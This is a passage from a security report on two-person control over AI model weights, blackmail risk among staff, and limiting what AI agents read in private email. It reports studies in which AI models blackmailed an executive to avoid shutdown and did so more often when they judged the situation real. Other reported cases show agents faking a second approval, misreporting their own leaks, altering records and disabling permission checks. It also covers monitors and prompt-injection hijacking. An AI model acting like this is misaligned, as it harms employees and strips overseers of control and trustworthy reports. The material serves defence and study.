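Companies usually adopt the rule to protect the asset, but it can also protect the engineer, provided the blackmailer knows about it.

### Why it helps to be unable to comply

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that in bargaining, "weakness is often strength". Nobody gains by pressing for a concession that the other side cannot make, so people can sometimes do better by giving up their freedom to choose. Some shops put up signs saying that the staff cannot open the safe, because a robber who believes this has no reason to threaten the cashier.

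The rule protects staff mainly by deterring threats, so potential blackmailers have to know about it beforehand. Once someone has made a threat, the rule can leave the target slightly worse off. In the first example of the blackmail model, a target who cannot comply loses 80 units instead of 70, unless the blackmailer realises that exposure would achieve nothing and gives up. But if publicising the rule cut an employee's chance of ever facing blackmail from 5% to 1%, the expected loss would fall from 3.5 units to 0.8.

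A company should therefore announce the rule but keep quiet about any gaps in it. The inability also has to be real. If the engineer can get the second approval from a friend who never checks, the blackmailer will tell the engineer to ask that friend.

### Missile crews and cipher keys

The best-known version of the rule comes from American nuclear weapons work. At least two authorised people must be present for any task that gives access to a weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Some areas are "no-lone zones", where nobody may ever be alone.

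In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to send the same command before anything launches. In the 1970s, missile officers told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that one man could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string, once his partner could no longer stop him. Even then, he would have needed the second crew to send the same command.

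The two-person rule for nuclear launches applies to the people who carry out a launch order, who also undergo continuing reliability checks, but not to the president, who can give the order alone. AI developers face a similar problem with executives, who may be able to overrule the people meant to check them.

Governments protect their most sensitive cipher keys in a similar way. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and could often copy them while alone. Under the American practice of two-person integrity, a safe for top secret keys has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations or handle the keys alone.

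ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, has a similar safeguard for the master key that computers use to check that domain name records are genuine. At each of its two sites, seven outside volunteers look after the credentials that unlock the key, and at least three of them normally have to attend before anyone can use it. ICANN staff control the safes, and the whole procedure is streamed online.

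Mathematics can also enforce the two-person rule. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret number into shares so that any two reveal it and one alone reveals nothing. If the secret is 7, the system draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3. The first person receives the point at 1, where the line's height is 10, and the second receives the point at 2, where it is 13. Together they can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. Either person alone has only one point, and a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint of the secret.

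Once two people combine their shares, however, the whole secret exists on a computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. Newer methods let several devices jointly produce a signature without assembling the key. A comparable method for AI would let researchers run a model without any of them being able to copy its weights.

### How it works in software

In a 2023 post, Anthropic described two-party control as necessary for securing advanced AI and proposed applying it to every system used to develop, train, host and deploy leading models. Large technology companies already used the method, and Anthropic argued that young AI companies could afford it too. For an engineer who needs to move a set of weights, it would work roughly like this:

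1. The engineer starts with no standing access to the weights.
2. The engineer requests a particular kind of access and gives a reason.
3. A colleague checks the reason and approves or refuses.
4. The system grants the access for a limited time and then removes it.
5. A log records the request, the reason, the approver and everything the engineer did.

Several of these steps help even if the approver is careless. Because access expires, an engineer whose blackmailer wants something every month has to file a new request each time. An engineer who has to invent a reason also leaves a written lie that somebody can check later. In the blackmail model, that raises C, the cost of complying. The log must be kept where neither the engineer nor the approver can edit it.

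The system also has to verify that two different people took part, since a thief with two stolen passwords could otherwise play both roles. Anthropic therefore uses physical security keys for logging in, accepts only approved devices on systems that contain weights, and makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, according to its February 2026 risk report. These measures work well against a remote thief, but they don't stop an engineer who is being blackmailed from using their own key on an approved computer.

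### How many people a blackmailer can choose from

Nobody knows what share of people with privileged access would give in to blackmail, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a blackmailer could coerce any given authorised person with probability 0.02. If two particular people must act together and their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that the blackmailer could coerce both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

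But their weaknesses may well be related. They may have been at the same party, or a stolen file may contain secrets about both. If each has probability p and the correlation between them is r, the chance of coercing both is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With r at 0.2, this comes to 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.0196 = 0.0043, or about one in 230. Even this fairly modest correlation makes failure almost 11 times as likely as it would be with no correlation.

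In 2014 the US Air Force suspended about 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing that others had. There is no sign that anyone tried to blackmail them, but someone who had learned of the cheating earlier could have used it to threaten both members of many crews.

These calculations also assume that the company has fixed who the two people are. A blackmailer can usually choose whoever is easiest to coerce from everyone with access. If n people are authorised and their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that at least one can be coerced is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that exactly one can be coerced, n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹, gives the chance that at least two can be. The table compares a pool of 50 with a pool of five. In the last column, a coerced person makes a single request and the software picks the approver at random from the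 rest of the pool.

| Authorised people | One person can act alone | Two needed, requester chooses the approver | Two needed, software chooses the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Adding a second signature reduces the risk less than shrinking the pool or preventing requesters from choosing their approver. In a pool of 50 people, a second signature lowers the risk from 64% to 26%. Cutting the pool to five lowers it from 64% to 9.6%, even without a second signature. If the pool stays at 50 and two signatures are required, preventing requesters from choosing their approver lowers the risk from 26% to less than 1%.

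The last column assumes the requester gets only one try. An engineer who can cancel a request and resubmit it will eventually be assigned a coerced colleague, which brings the risk back towards 26%. A refusal or an unexplained cancellation should therefore block further requests until someone has looked into it.

The first two columns give the chance that suitable victims exist, but a blackmailer still has to find them. Approaching people at random would be dangerous for the blackmailer. If one in ten of those who refuse reports the threat, the chance that all of 20 refusals go unreported is only 12%. A blackmailer who already has stolen messages can choose targets much better, so the company should not rely on blackmailers choosing badly.

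In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, took a large number of its files. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then announced a two-person rule for system administrators. He later said the agency would cut the number of administrators by about 90%, mostly by automating their work.

If the pool has only five people, illness and holidays can leave too few available. The five probably also know each other well, which raises the correlation between them. They are easy to identify, so each may attract more attention from blackmailers than any one of 50 would. A company could reasonably choose ten or 15 people from different teams.

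### Ways around the second person

**Approval without checking.** The table's figures apply only if honest approvers spot every bad request. If they let through one in ten, the risk in the last column rises from 0.7% to about 7% for the larger pool, and from 0.1% to about 1% for the smaller one.

The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually has to ask an employee before it runs a command that is not on an approved list. Anthropic admitted that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and employees stop being careful. Most employees also approve code changes automatically. Someone approving a trusted colleague's request has the same reasons to be careless, and may find it rude to ask questions.

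The best protection is to keep approval requests rare enough that people read them. A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending fake requests that they should refuse. If they refuse 30 in a row, the company can be about 95% confident that they would approve fewer than one in ten bad requests, at least when those requests are no more convincing than the tests.

**Shared passwords and keys.** Requiring two people to approve an action adds no protection if one person can use both sets of credentials. Reuters reported in 2013 that Snowden had persuaded colleagues to give him their passwords, which he denied. People in small, friendly teams share credentials because it saves time, and a blackmailed engineer may only need to borrow a colleague's unlocked laptop. Fingerprint checks at the moment of approval would make this harder.

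**The approver may be coerced or intimidated.** If the second person is a subordinate who does not dare refuse, a blackmailer needs to coerce only the requester. Approvers should come from a different team, report to a different manager, and be able to refuse without giving a reason. They could also have a duress code, which burglar alarm companies have long offered their customers. Entering it would appear to approve the request but would alert security and block the release of the weights.

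An engineer can give away some valuable information without anyone's approval. RAND noted in its 2024 study of weight security that a model's architecture, or basic design, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Many more people need to know the architecture than need to copy the weights. One person acting alone can also record other people's conversations. According to The Korea Daily, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on charges of hiding a recording device in the company's executive conference room. The report does not mention blackmail, but a blackmailer could demand the same thing, and a two-person rule for access to weights would not prevent it.

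A blackmailer can demand inaction, such as ignoring an alert, which one engineer can do alone. The company can counter some of these demands by making inaction visible. An alert that nobody answers within an hour could go automatically to another person, and closing an alert could require two signatures. A release could require two reviewers to state in writing that the tests were adequate, and either of them could stop it. In general, a company should require two people for the dangerous choice and let anyone make the safe one alone.

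Exemptions from safeguards should expire. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its filters for dangerous biology questions to traffic from outside workers who rated its models' answers, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. This was apparently an oversight, and Anthropic later found no evidence of concerning misuse. But a blackmailed employee could create the same kind of gap on purpose, and it would stay open without any further action. If exemptions ended after 30 days unless two people renewed them, the employee would have to request a renewal every 30 days to keep the gap open.

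**Emergencies.** A company will want a way to act when a system is failing and the second person is unreachable. A blackmailer who knows this will tell the engineer to declare an emergency. But strict rules can lock everyone out. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a key ceremony because one of its safes would not open. Two months later, the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling, so several sent their safe keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely. ICANN also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, in case the next ceremonies could not take place.

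ICANN coped partly because it had time to plan and carried out the exception in public. For faster emergencies, a company could keep two people on call at all times. If it must let one person act alone, it should alert several colleagues immediately and let that person only restore or shut down a system. That person should never have permission to copy weights, because very few real emergencies require an engineer to send a model somewhere new.

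**An AI agent as one of the two.** An agent that works through an employee's account should count as that employee. Otherwise, one blackmailed engineer could make a request and have their own agent approve it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent used a second account it controlled to fake approval for its own change. The use of two accounts therefore doesn't prove that two people, or even one, were involved.

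An independent AI reviewer is a better idea. Unlike a human, it has no marriage or career to threaten, but an outsider may be able to fool it with the wording of a request. Two copies of the same model would also tend to fall for the same trick, so the correlation in the formula above would be close to 1 and the second copy would add almost no protection.

Anthropic uses AI reviewers to look for misbehaviour by its coding agents. Anthropic says the reviewer caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks in one early evaluation. In real use it flagged about 10,000 actions a week, and after further filtering by AI, a human researcher read only about 20 transcripts. A reviewer like this would be a valuable third check on requests for weights. Replacing the second human with it would mean relying on nobody finding wording that gets past it.

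An AI agent can also take a dangerous action without either person's approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring records to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the deletion. A two-person rule has to cover whatever an agent can do on an employee's behalf, or a coerced employee can delegate the dangerous action to an agent.

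### What AI developers have adopted

Many AI companies still use the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 study, which defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals making a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

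RAND recommended reducing the number of people who could access weights, but the 32 experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to around the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The arithmetic above supports the first group's view if everyone with access can copy the weights. RAND proposed giving most researchers restricted tools that let them use a model but not copy it, which is a sensible way to narrow the dispute.

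At level 4, RAND's measures include logging all access, running an advanced insider-threat programme and occasionally testing employees' integrity. At level 5, the company supervises everyone who comes near the stored weights and actively protects executives and others who handle sensitive material. RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It also warned that strong defences in one area do not make up for weak ones in another, so better software would not compensate for staff a spy could pressure.

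Anthropic has published the most detail about two-person control. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. In October 2024, the company described plans to replace permanent access to model weights with temporary access that carries as few permissions as possible. Employees would have to justify their access, use a physical security device and get another employee's approval. By May 2025, Anthropic had listed two-party authorization among the security measures for its ASL-3 standard, which protects models that could seriously help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

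That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard's goal. The earlier policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition depends mainly on access, not skill, so it covers people a blackmailer would look for, such as an ordinary engineer with gambling debts who is allowed to request access.

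Despite the exclusion, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and it limits how quickly data can leave sensitive systems, which gives it more time to notice a theft of several terabytes. But it does not claim these measures would be enough to stop such engineers, and wrote that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic also withheld a note about its two-person control for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many people may approve a request or who chooses them. Judging by the table, those details could greatly change the risk.

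*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists two-party approval, still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, and says that no leading developer can yet stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, estimates that leading developers are at roughly RAND's level 3. Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's account suggests that the estimate overstates how well developers are protected against blackmail.

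Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a much more ambitious standard for companies whose AI can automate or greatly speed up research. Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive and security close to RAND's level 4. But it recommends these measures for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. That argument is plausible for measures that slow research a great deal, but it is much weaker for requiring a randomly chosen approver when someone copies a model, which would hardly affect the company's competitive position.

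To monitor itself more closely, Anthropic aims to have complete central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This could catch a coerced pair whom the two-person rule had missed, though perhaps only after the weights had been stolen.

Less is known about other companies. The Korea Daily reported in October 2026 that Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets, and that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' actions and the documents they open. Facade may detect a blackmailed engineer, but unlike a required second signature, it does not prevent the engineer from complying.

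### What it costs researchers

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Researchers run many small experiments, and each wait for approval delays the next one. The delays affect safety research too, since people who study a model's internal workings often need unusually deep access to it.

The time this rule takes depends on how many actions it covers. Suppose 100 researchers each make two requests a week, wait 15 minutes for an answer and take up five minutes of an approver's time. That comes to about 67 hours a week, or 1.7% of the group's time if everyone works 40 hours. If each researcher made four requests a day, it would take about 17%, and the approvers would probably stop reading the requests. If only ten people needed to copy weights, and each did so once a week, it would take less than three and a half hours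 a week.

These figures are invented, and the interruption may hurt more than the wait, but they still point to a narrow rule. Copying weights, disabling a safeguard and approving a release are rare enough for a second person to review each one properly. Most experiments can go through restricted tools without anyone's approval, as RAND suggested and Anthropic planned in 2024.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also urges companies to ask staff what they need before tightening security. That would be especially wise before introducing a two-person rule, because people who find the rule unbearable will start sharing passwords.

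It is harder to estimate how much the strictest measures reduce productivity. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its safety roadmap that it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was running work on them to measure the loss of productivity. It had postponed the project in May to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements. It also doubted then that completely isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might already exist. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it has not said how much the prototypes slowed its researchers.

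## Limiting what AI agents can learn from private messages

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in charge of the email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. According to TIC's en la Web's *Lo que el estudio de Anthropic sobre IA chantajista no resuelve* (2026), Anthropic tested 16 models, and the rate of blackmail reached 96%. The test was artificial because the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's ethical options, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use.

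heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic found that training a model on a small set of conversations in which it advises people about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in such tests to zero. Some other models still resort to blackmail. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a rerun of the scenario on a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to believe statements in its instructions. The model blackmailed someone in 13 of 120 runs, although it had been given no goal to pursue. Telling it that the mailbox was real made no clear difference.

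A perfect score on a famous test is only modest reassurance, because a model may behave better when it recognizes the test. In Anthropic's original experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. When *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked several models whether they were in a test, most of the answers were yes, though the question itself may have given this away. Anthropic's alignment blog has also described agents that altered records or hid a code change in other simulated workplaces.

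The model could threaten the executive only because it had read about the affair in the mail. If it had read only about the shutdown, it would have had no leverage, whatever its goals were. An employer cannot easily check an AI model's goals, but it can decide which messages the model reads.

### What an agent sees, passes on and keeps

An employer can try to stop an agent from seeing a secret, try to stop it from using or passing on a secret it has seen, or make sure it does not keep the secret after finishing the task. These approaches offer very different protection if the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its operator does not want, or if an outsider has hijacked it by planting instructions in something it reads.

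Telling an agent to be discreet works only if it follows instructions. A misaligned agent may ignore them, and a hijacked agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead. A filter on outgoing messages does not depend on the agent obeying, but privacy filters usually look for information going to the wrong person. In Anthropic's simulation, the threat went to the executive, who already knew about the affair. A filter that checked only whether the recipient was allowed to know the contents could have let the threat through.

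Deleting what an agent has read protects a secret from someone who later steals the agent's records or hijacks it. Deletion does little against an agent that is already hostile, because sending a threat takes only seconds. An agent that never saw the secret cannot reveal it, even if an attacker controls the agent completely.

Discretion and deletion are still useful because agents are careless far more often than they are hostile. A careless agent can also give a human the means to blackmail someone, for example by mentioning a manager's debts in a message to a colleague.

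In many places, limiting what an agent reads is also a legal duty. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and Article 25 requires it to design its systems to respect that limit. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) points out that American health-privacy rules and Quebec's Law 25 contain similar principles. The paper counts it as a violation if a scheduling agent passes on a patient's full medical history when only the appointment date matters, even if no outsider sees it. California's privacy law, which covers employees, also limits companies to the data reasonably necessary for their purpose.

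The GDPR protects the people who write to an employee as well as the employee. Someone having an affair with an employee, for example, never agreed to let the company's AI agent read their messages. A company that gives an agent access to a whole mailbox to book meetings would find it hard to argue that the agent needs all of it.

### How often agents pass on what they read

Several research groups have measured how often agents carelessly disclose private information during office work and other everyday tasks. The results show how far an employer can rely on an agent's discretion, but they cannot show how often an agent would threaten anyone, because the studies did not measure blackmail.

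*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. For each request, some of the information in the apps belonged in the answer and some did not. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of cases, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. In a follow-up test, one agent put confidential personnel information about three people into a status update for a colleague.

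Goel and Gurevych searched for requests that were likely to cause leaks, so the average leak rate is probably much higher than it would be in ordinary use. The differences between agents are more informative than the average. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks. An employer who chose an agent for its competence alone could easily pick one of those that leak most often.

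*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 125 workplace tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to a customer. In each task, the agent normally came across four pieces of information it needed to pass on and four it should have withheld. Depending on the model, agents disclosed at least one piece of sensitive information in 16% to 51% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also left out almost half of the information it needed to include, so it may have leaked less mainly because it shared less overall.

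In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea each tested three agents ten times on each of 12 longer tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. The agents did everything correctly and safely in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute. One agent scored 58% at one institute and 35% at the other on the same tasks, so these percentages are not very precise.

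The agents in the joint test were good at protecting passwords and similar credentials. They did worse when the sensitivity of a fact depended on context, as it does with most blackmail material. For example, a dinner reservation for two can suggest an affair, but it looks harmless to anyone who does not know whom the employee is married to.

Baek and colleagues also found that an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag. It then told the customer about the flag and recorded that it had not.

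Some conditions make leaks more likely. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 tasks with more necessary and sensitive items, it disclosed something sensitive in a larger share of tasks and left out more of the necessary information. When the simulated user listed sources for it to consult without removing anything sensitive from them, its violation rate nearly doubled. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, so employers can't assume that a more capable model will leak less.

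Agents also have far fewer chances to leak private information when they only click buttons or fill in short fields than when they write longer text. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. Each task came with a private chat, email or note that mixed useful information with irrelevant personal facts. At least one of the models leaked something in 89 of 96 cases when the task was to write a forum post, but in only one of 26 when it was to add a product to a wish list.

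An employer that checks only an agent's final answer will miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran five models on 1,000 scenarios in which one agent delegated work to another. The final answer leaked private data in 27.2% of runs, but the messages between the agents did so in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, private data leaked inside the system but the final answer was clean. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, a check of final answers would miss about 60% of the runs with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but the agents leaked about as often without one.

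Better instructions can prevent many careless leaks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues told agents to use as little of the private data as possible and showed them examples. GPT-4o's leaks fell from 36% of tasks to 8.5%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 46% to 42%. A similar instruction helped GPT-5 much less in CI-Work, where violations fell from 28% of tasks to 21% and the share of needed information it passed on fell from 93% to 81%.

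Goel and Gurevych had the best results. Before writing anything, each of the three agents they tested had to name the recipient and what that person should know. The share of attempted tasks with a leak fell from 52% to 16%. The agents also became more useful, including all the needed information in 86% of cases, up from 63%. This may be partly because they refused fewer requests; GPT-5.4, one of the three, had previously refused 42%.

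A few lines of text produced these large improvements. Every employer that uses such agents should try adding these instructions, though they work only on agents that follow them.

### Building the limits into the system

The best place for a limit is in ordinary software outside the AI model, where the model cannot ignore or change it.

An agent's permissions should cover one task and expire when the task ends. To book a meeting, an agent needs to know when someone is free, but not what they are doing the rest of the time. Google and Microsoft already let people share when they are busy without sharing the titles of their appointments. Both also let a program see an email's sender and subject line without its text. Companies may still give agents access to the whole account because that is easier to set up and someone may want the agent to do more later.

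Restricting what an agent can send also reduces the risk of blackmail. For example, an agent that can only choose the date, time and place of an invitation has almost no way to deliver a threat.

When a task requires email, a search service should give the agent only the messages that match. Software should limit each search based on the user's request, for example to one correspondent and the past month. If the agent can choose any search terms, a hijacked agent can search for "divorce" or "final demand".

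Narrow searches give much less protection if the agent remembers everything it reads. Suppose a mailbox holds 20,000 messages, ten of which would reveal a secret, and each task shows the agent 30 messages. If those 30 are effectively a random selection, the chance that they include at least one of the ten is about 1.5%. Over 200 tasks, an agent that remembers everything has about a 95% chance of learning the secret, while an agent that starts each task with an empty memory will know it during only about three of them. The risk could be higher for a scheduling agent, because messages about an affair are often about when and where to meet.

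Sharing one memory among several employees would be even worse, because the agent could collect secrets about both people who must approve a dangerous action. Whoever controlled the agent could then defeat a two-person rule more easily.

A separate filter can remove sensitive passages before the agent reads a message. The filter may also be an AI model that reads those passages, but it needs no memory, tools or way to contact anyone, so it has little opportunity to misuse them.

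Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried such a filter with GPT-4o, and leaks fell from 36% of tasks to 14%. Their instruction prevented more leaks by a careless agent, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks slightly more. The filter would probably work better than the instruction for a hijacked agent, because an attacker can override an instruction but cannot make the agent reveal text it never received.

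A filter needs information about the task. Goel and Gurevych had another AI model remove private details from finished messages without telling it what the user had asked for. Leaks fell from 38% to 10%, but the share of messages with all the needed information fell from 63% to 22.5%. El Yagoubi and colleagues did better with a filter that had a list of the facts each task required. In 120 scenarios, it cut leaks between agents and into their shared memory from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of successful tasks fell only from 78.6% to 73.9%. However, few companies could write such a list for every request.

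Simple filters that look for card numbers or identity numbers are not enough. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they detected had no such recognisable pattern. Often the agent had put a sensitive fact into its own words. These filters would also miss a mention of an affair, because it has no standard format.

When a task ends, software should delete the agent's copies of the messages it retrieved, along with its notes and unsent drafts, and the company should require the AI provider to delete its copies too. The agent should also have nowhere to save files that would survive this deletion, because it could otherwise leave itself a note for the next task.

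Finally, an agent that reads personal mail should have no access to infrastructure controls or model weights. Anyone can email an employee and try to plant instructions in the message. If the agent that reads it can also open doors or change the settings of a cooling system, an attacker who hijacks the agent can use those controls without blackmailing anybody. The company should use separate agents with separate accounts for the two jobs, and allow only short messages in a fixed format between them, since free text between agents leaked so often in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests. The mail agent could still threaten a person who has access to the controls, so the company also has to limit what the agent can learn about that person.

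### A scheduling agent for a data-centre manager

Suppose a data centre manager can let visitors into the server hall. The manager attends an addiction clinic every Thursday at five and owes money to a lender who sends reminders to the manager's work address. A cooling contractor emails asking for a two-hour visit next week, and the manager asks an AI agent to arrange it.

An agent with access to the manager's whole account can read about the clinic and the debt while looking for a free afternoon. A careless agent might tell the contractor that the manager will be at the clinic on Thursday. Someone who hides instructions in the contractor's email might hijack the agent and make it threaten to tell the manager's employer about the debt unless the manager admits an extra visitor. The table compares this arrangement with a more limited one.

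| Step | Agent with the whole account | Agent with limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Can open every message | Receives only the contractor's email, which the manager selects |
| Find a time | Reads the titles and notes of all appointments | Receives three free two-hour slots from the calendar software |
| Reply | Can write anything to anyone | Picks a slot, and the software sends a standard invitation to the contractor |
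| Finish | Remembers what it read | Starts the next task with an empty memory |
| Admit the visitor | May be able to use the manager's login | Has no account on the door system, where two people must approve the visit |

The agent with limited access never receives information about the clinic or the lender. If the contractor's email contains hidden instructions, the worst the agent can do is pick an inconvenient slot. The manager gives up very little, occasionally having to move a less important appointment personally to make room for the visit because the agent has no information about which appointments matter.

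Offering three slots also reveals less than showing the agent the whole week. Even an untitled appointment at the same time every Thursday could suggest treatment, and someone who knew the manager might guess what it was for.

Other requests are harder to limit in this way. In one of the Singapore–Korea tasks, the agent had to arrange a follow-up meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous one. The notes from that meeting mentioned that the agent's own company might sue the other. The agent needed the notes to write the summary, so it would see the possible lawsuit unless somebody removed it first. If the data-centre manager wanted a similar summary, a separate agent could write it with access only to the file of meeting notes, and the manager could check it before it was sent. The manager would still rely partly on the agent's discretion, but only for the contents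 of that file.

### What the limits cost

Limiting an agent's access does little to reduce its usefulness when the company knows in advance what a task requires, as it does with scheduling, but much more for open-ended requests such as "deal with my inbox", where the agent's value comes from reading everything. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested the trade-off in 50 scenarios with strict settings that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other, and only 35% to 65% of tasks succeeded. That is a severe loss, though few companies would need settings that strict.

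A company could apply the tightest limits only to people with privileged access. If there are a few dozen of them, the lost convenience is small compared with the value of what they protect. But other employees write to and about these people. An agent that reads the mailbox of an engineer's best friend at work may learn as much about the engineer as one that reads the engineer's own. The company should therefore at least give every employee's agent a separate memory.

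The company also controls only part of this exposure. People mostly discuss their affairs and debts on their own phones and accounts, where they may use AI agents that their employer doesn't know about. If the agents at work are too restricted, some employees will forward their work email to a personal agent, which would leave the company worse off. An employer can explain the risk and recommend safer settings, but it cannot impose them on someone's private account.

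Filters also cannot remove every clue. Zharmagambetov and colleagues note that earlier research found AI models can infer many personal characteristics from large amounts of ordinary text. Even if a filter had deleted every intimate message, an agent could infer an affair from hotel receipts, changed travel plans and a sudden habit of working late. Limiting how much an agent reads and how long it keeps the information should help, because such guesses usually depend on combining many small facts.

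A guess also gives a blackmailer less leverage than a message does, because the people who hear it may not believe it. However, a target who knows the guess is right may fear that a suspicious spouse would soon find proof.

Protecting private messages is hardest to reconcile with keeping safety records. To find out whether an agent has misbehaved, a company needs to know what the agent read and did, and a full record includes the private messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked logs from 100 scenarios for each of five models and found private data in more than 60% of each model's logs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 85% for logs and 74% for the data it sent to outside tools. The logs included the model's written reasoning, which sometimes contained facts it then withheld.

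Complete logs could therefore become another archive of staff secrets for someone to steal, like the American clearance files. They also create a problem inside the company, because an AI system that searches all the logs for misbehaviour may read more private messages than any of the agents it monitors. This system should have no email account and no memory of earlier logs, and it should only be able to send a short alert to the security team.

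A company can reduce this conflict by keeping two records. The first would list which messages the agent opened, what it did and when, but not the text, and the company could keep it for years. The second would contain the full text of the messages and the agent's reasoning. The company would encrypt it, require two people to open it, and delete it after perhaps 30 days unless someone had reported a problem.

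If investigators needed the text later, they could use the list to look for the original messages in the employee's mailbox. But a frightened employee may have deleted them, and the agent's reasoning would be gone in any case. A company that usually takes months to notice an intrusion should keep the full text for longer than 30 days, even though a thief could then steal more of it.

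## Vetting and disclosure at AI companies

A company that limits what AI agents can read about its staff still has to decide how much to ask them about their private lives. Leading AI companies have hired former intelligence officers, warned employees about spies and started watching for insider threats. Much less is public about how they would treat an employee who admitted to a secret that could be used to blackmail them.

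### What the companies do now

Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) takes these figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and reports that most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The category is broad enough that the figures don't show how many of these people a frightened employee could talk to. For example, Anthropic was advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer, who would normally study outside attackers.

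Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that Anthropic had recruited from the American intelligence agencies for such "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and tented areas.

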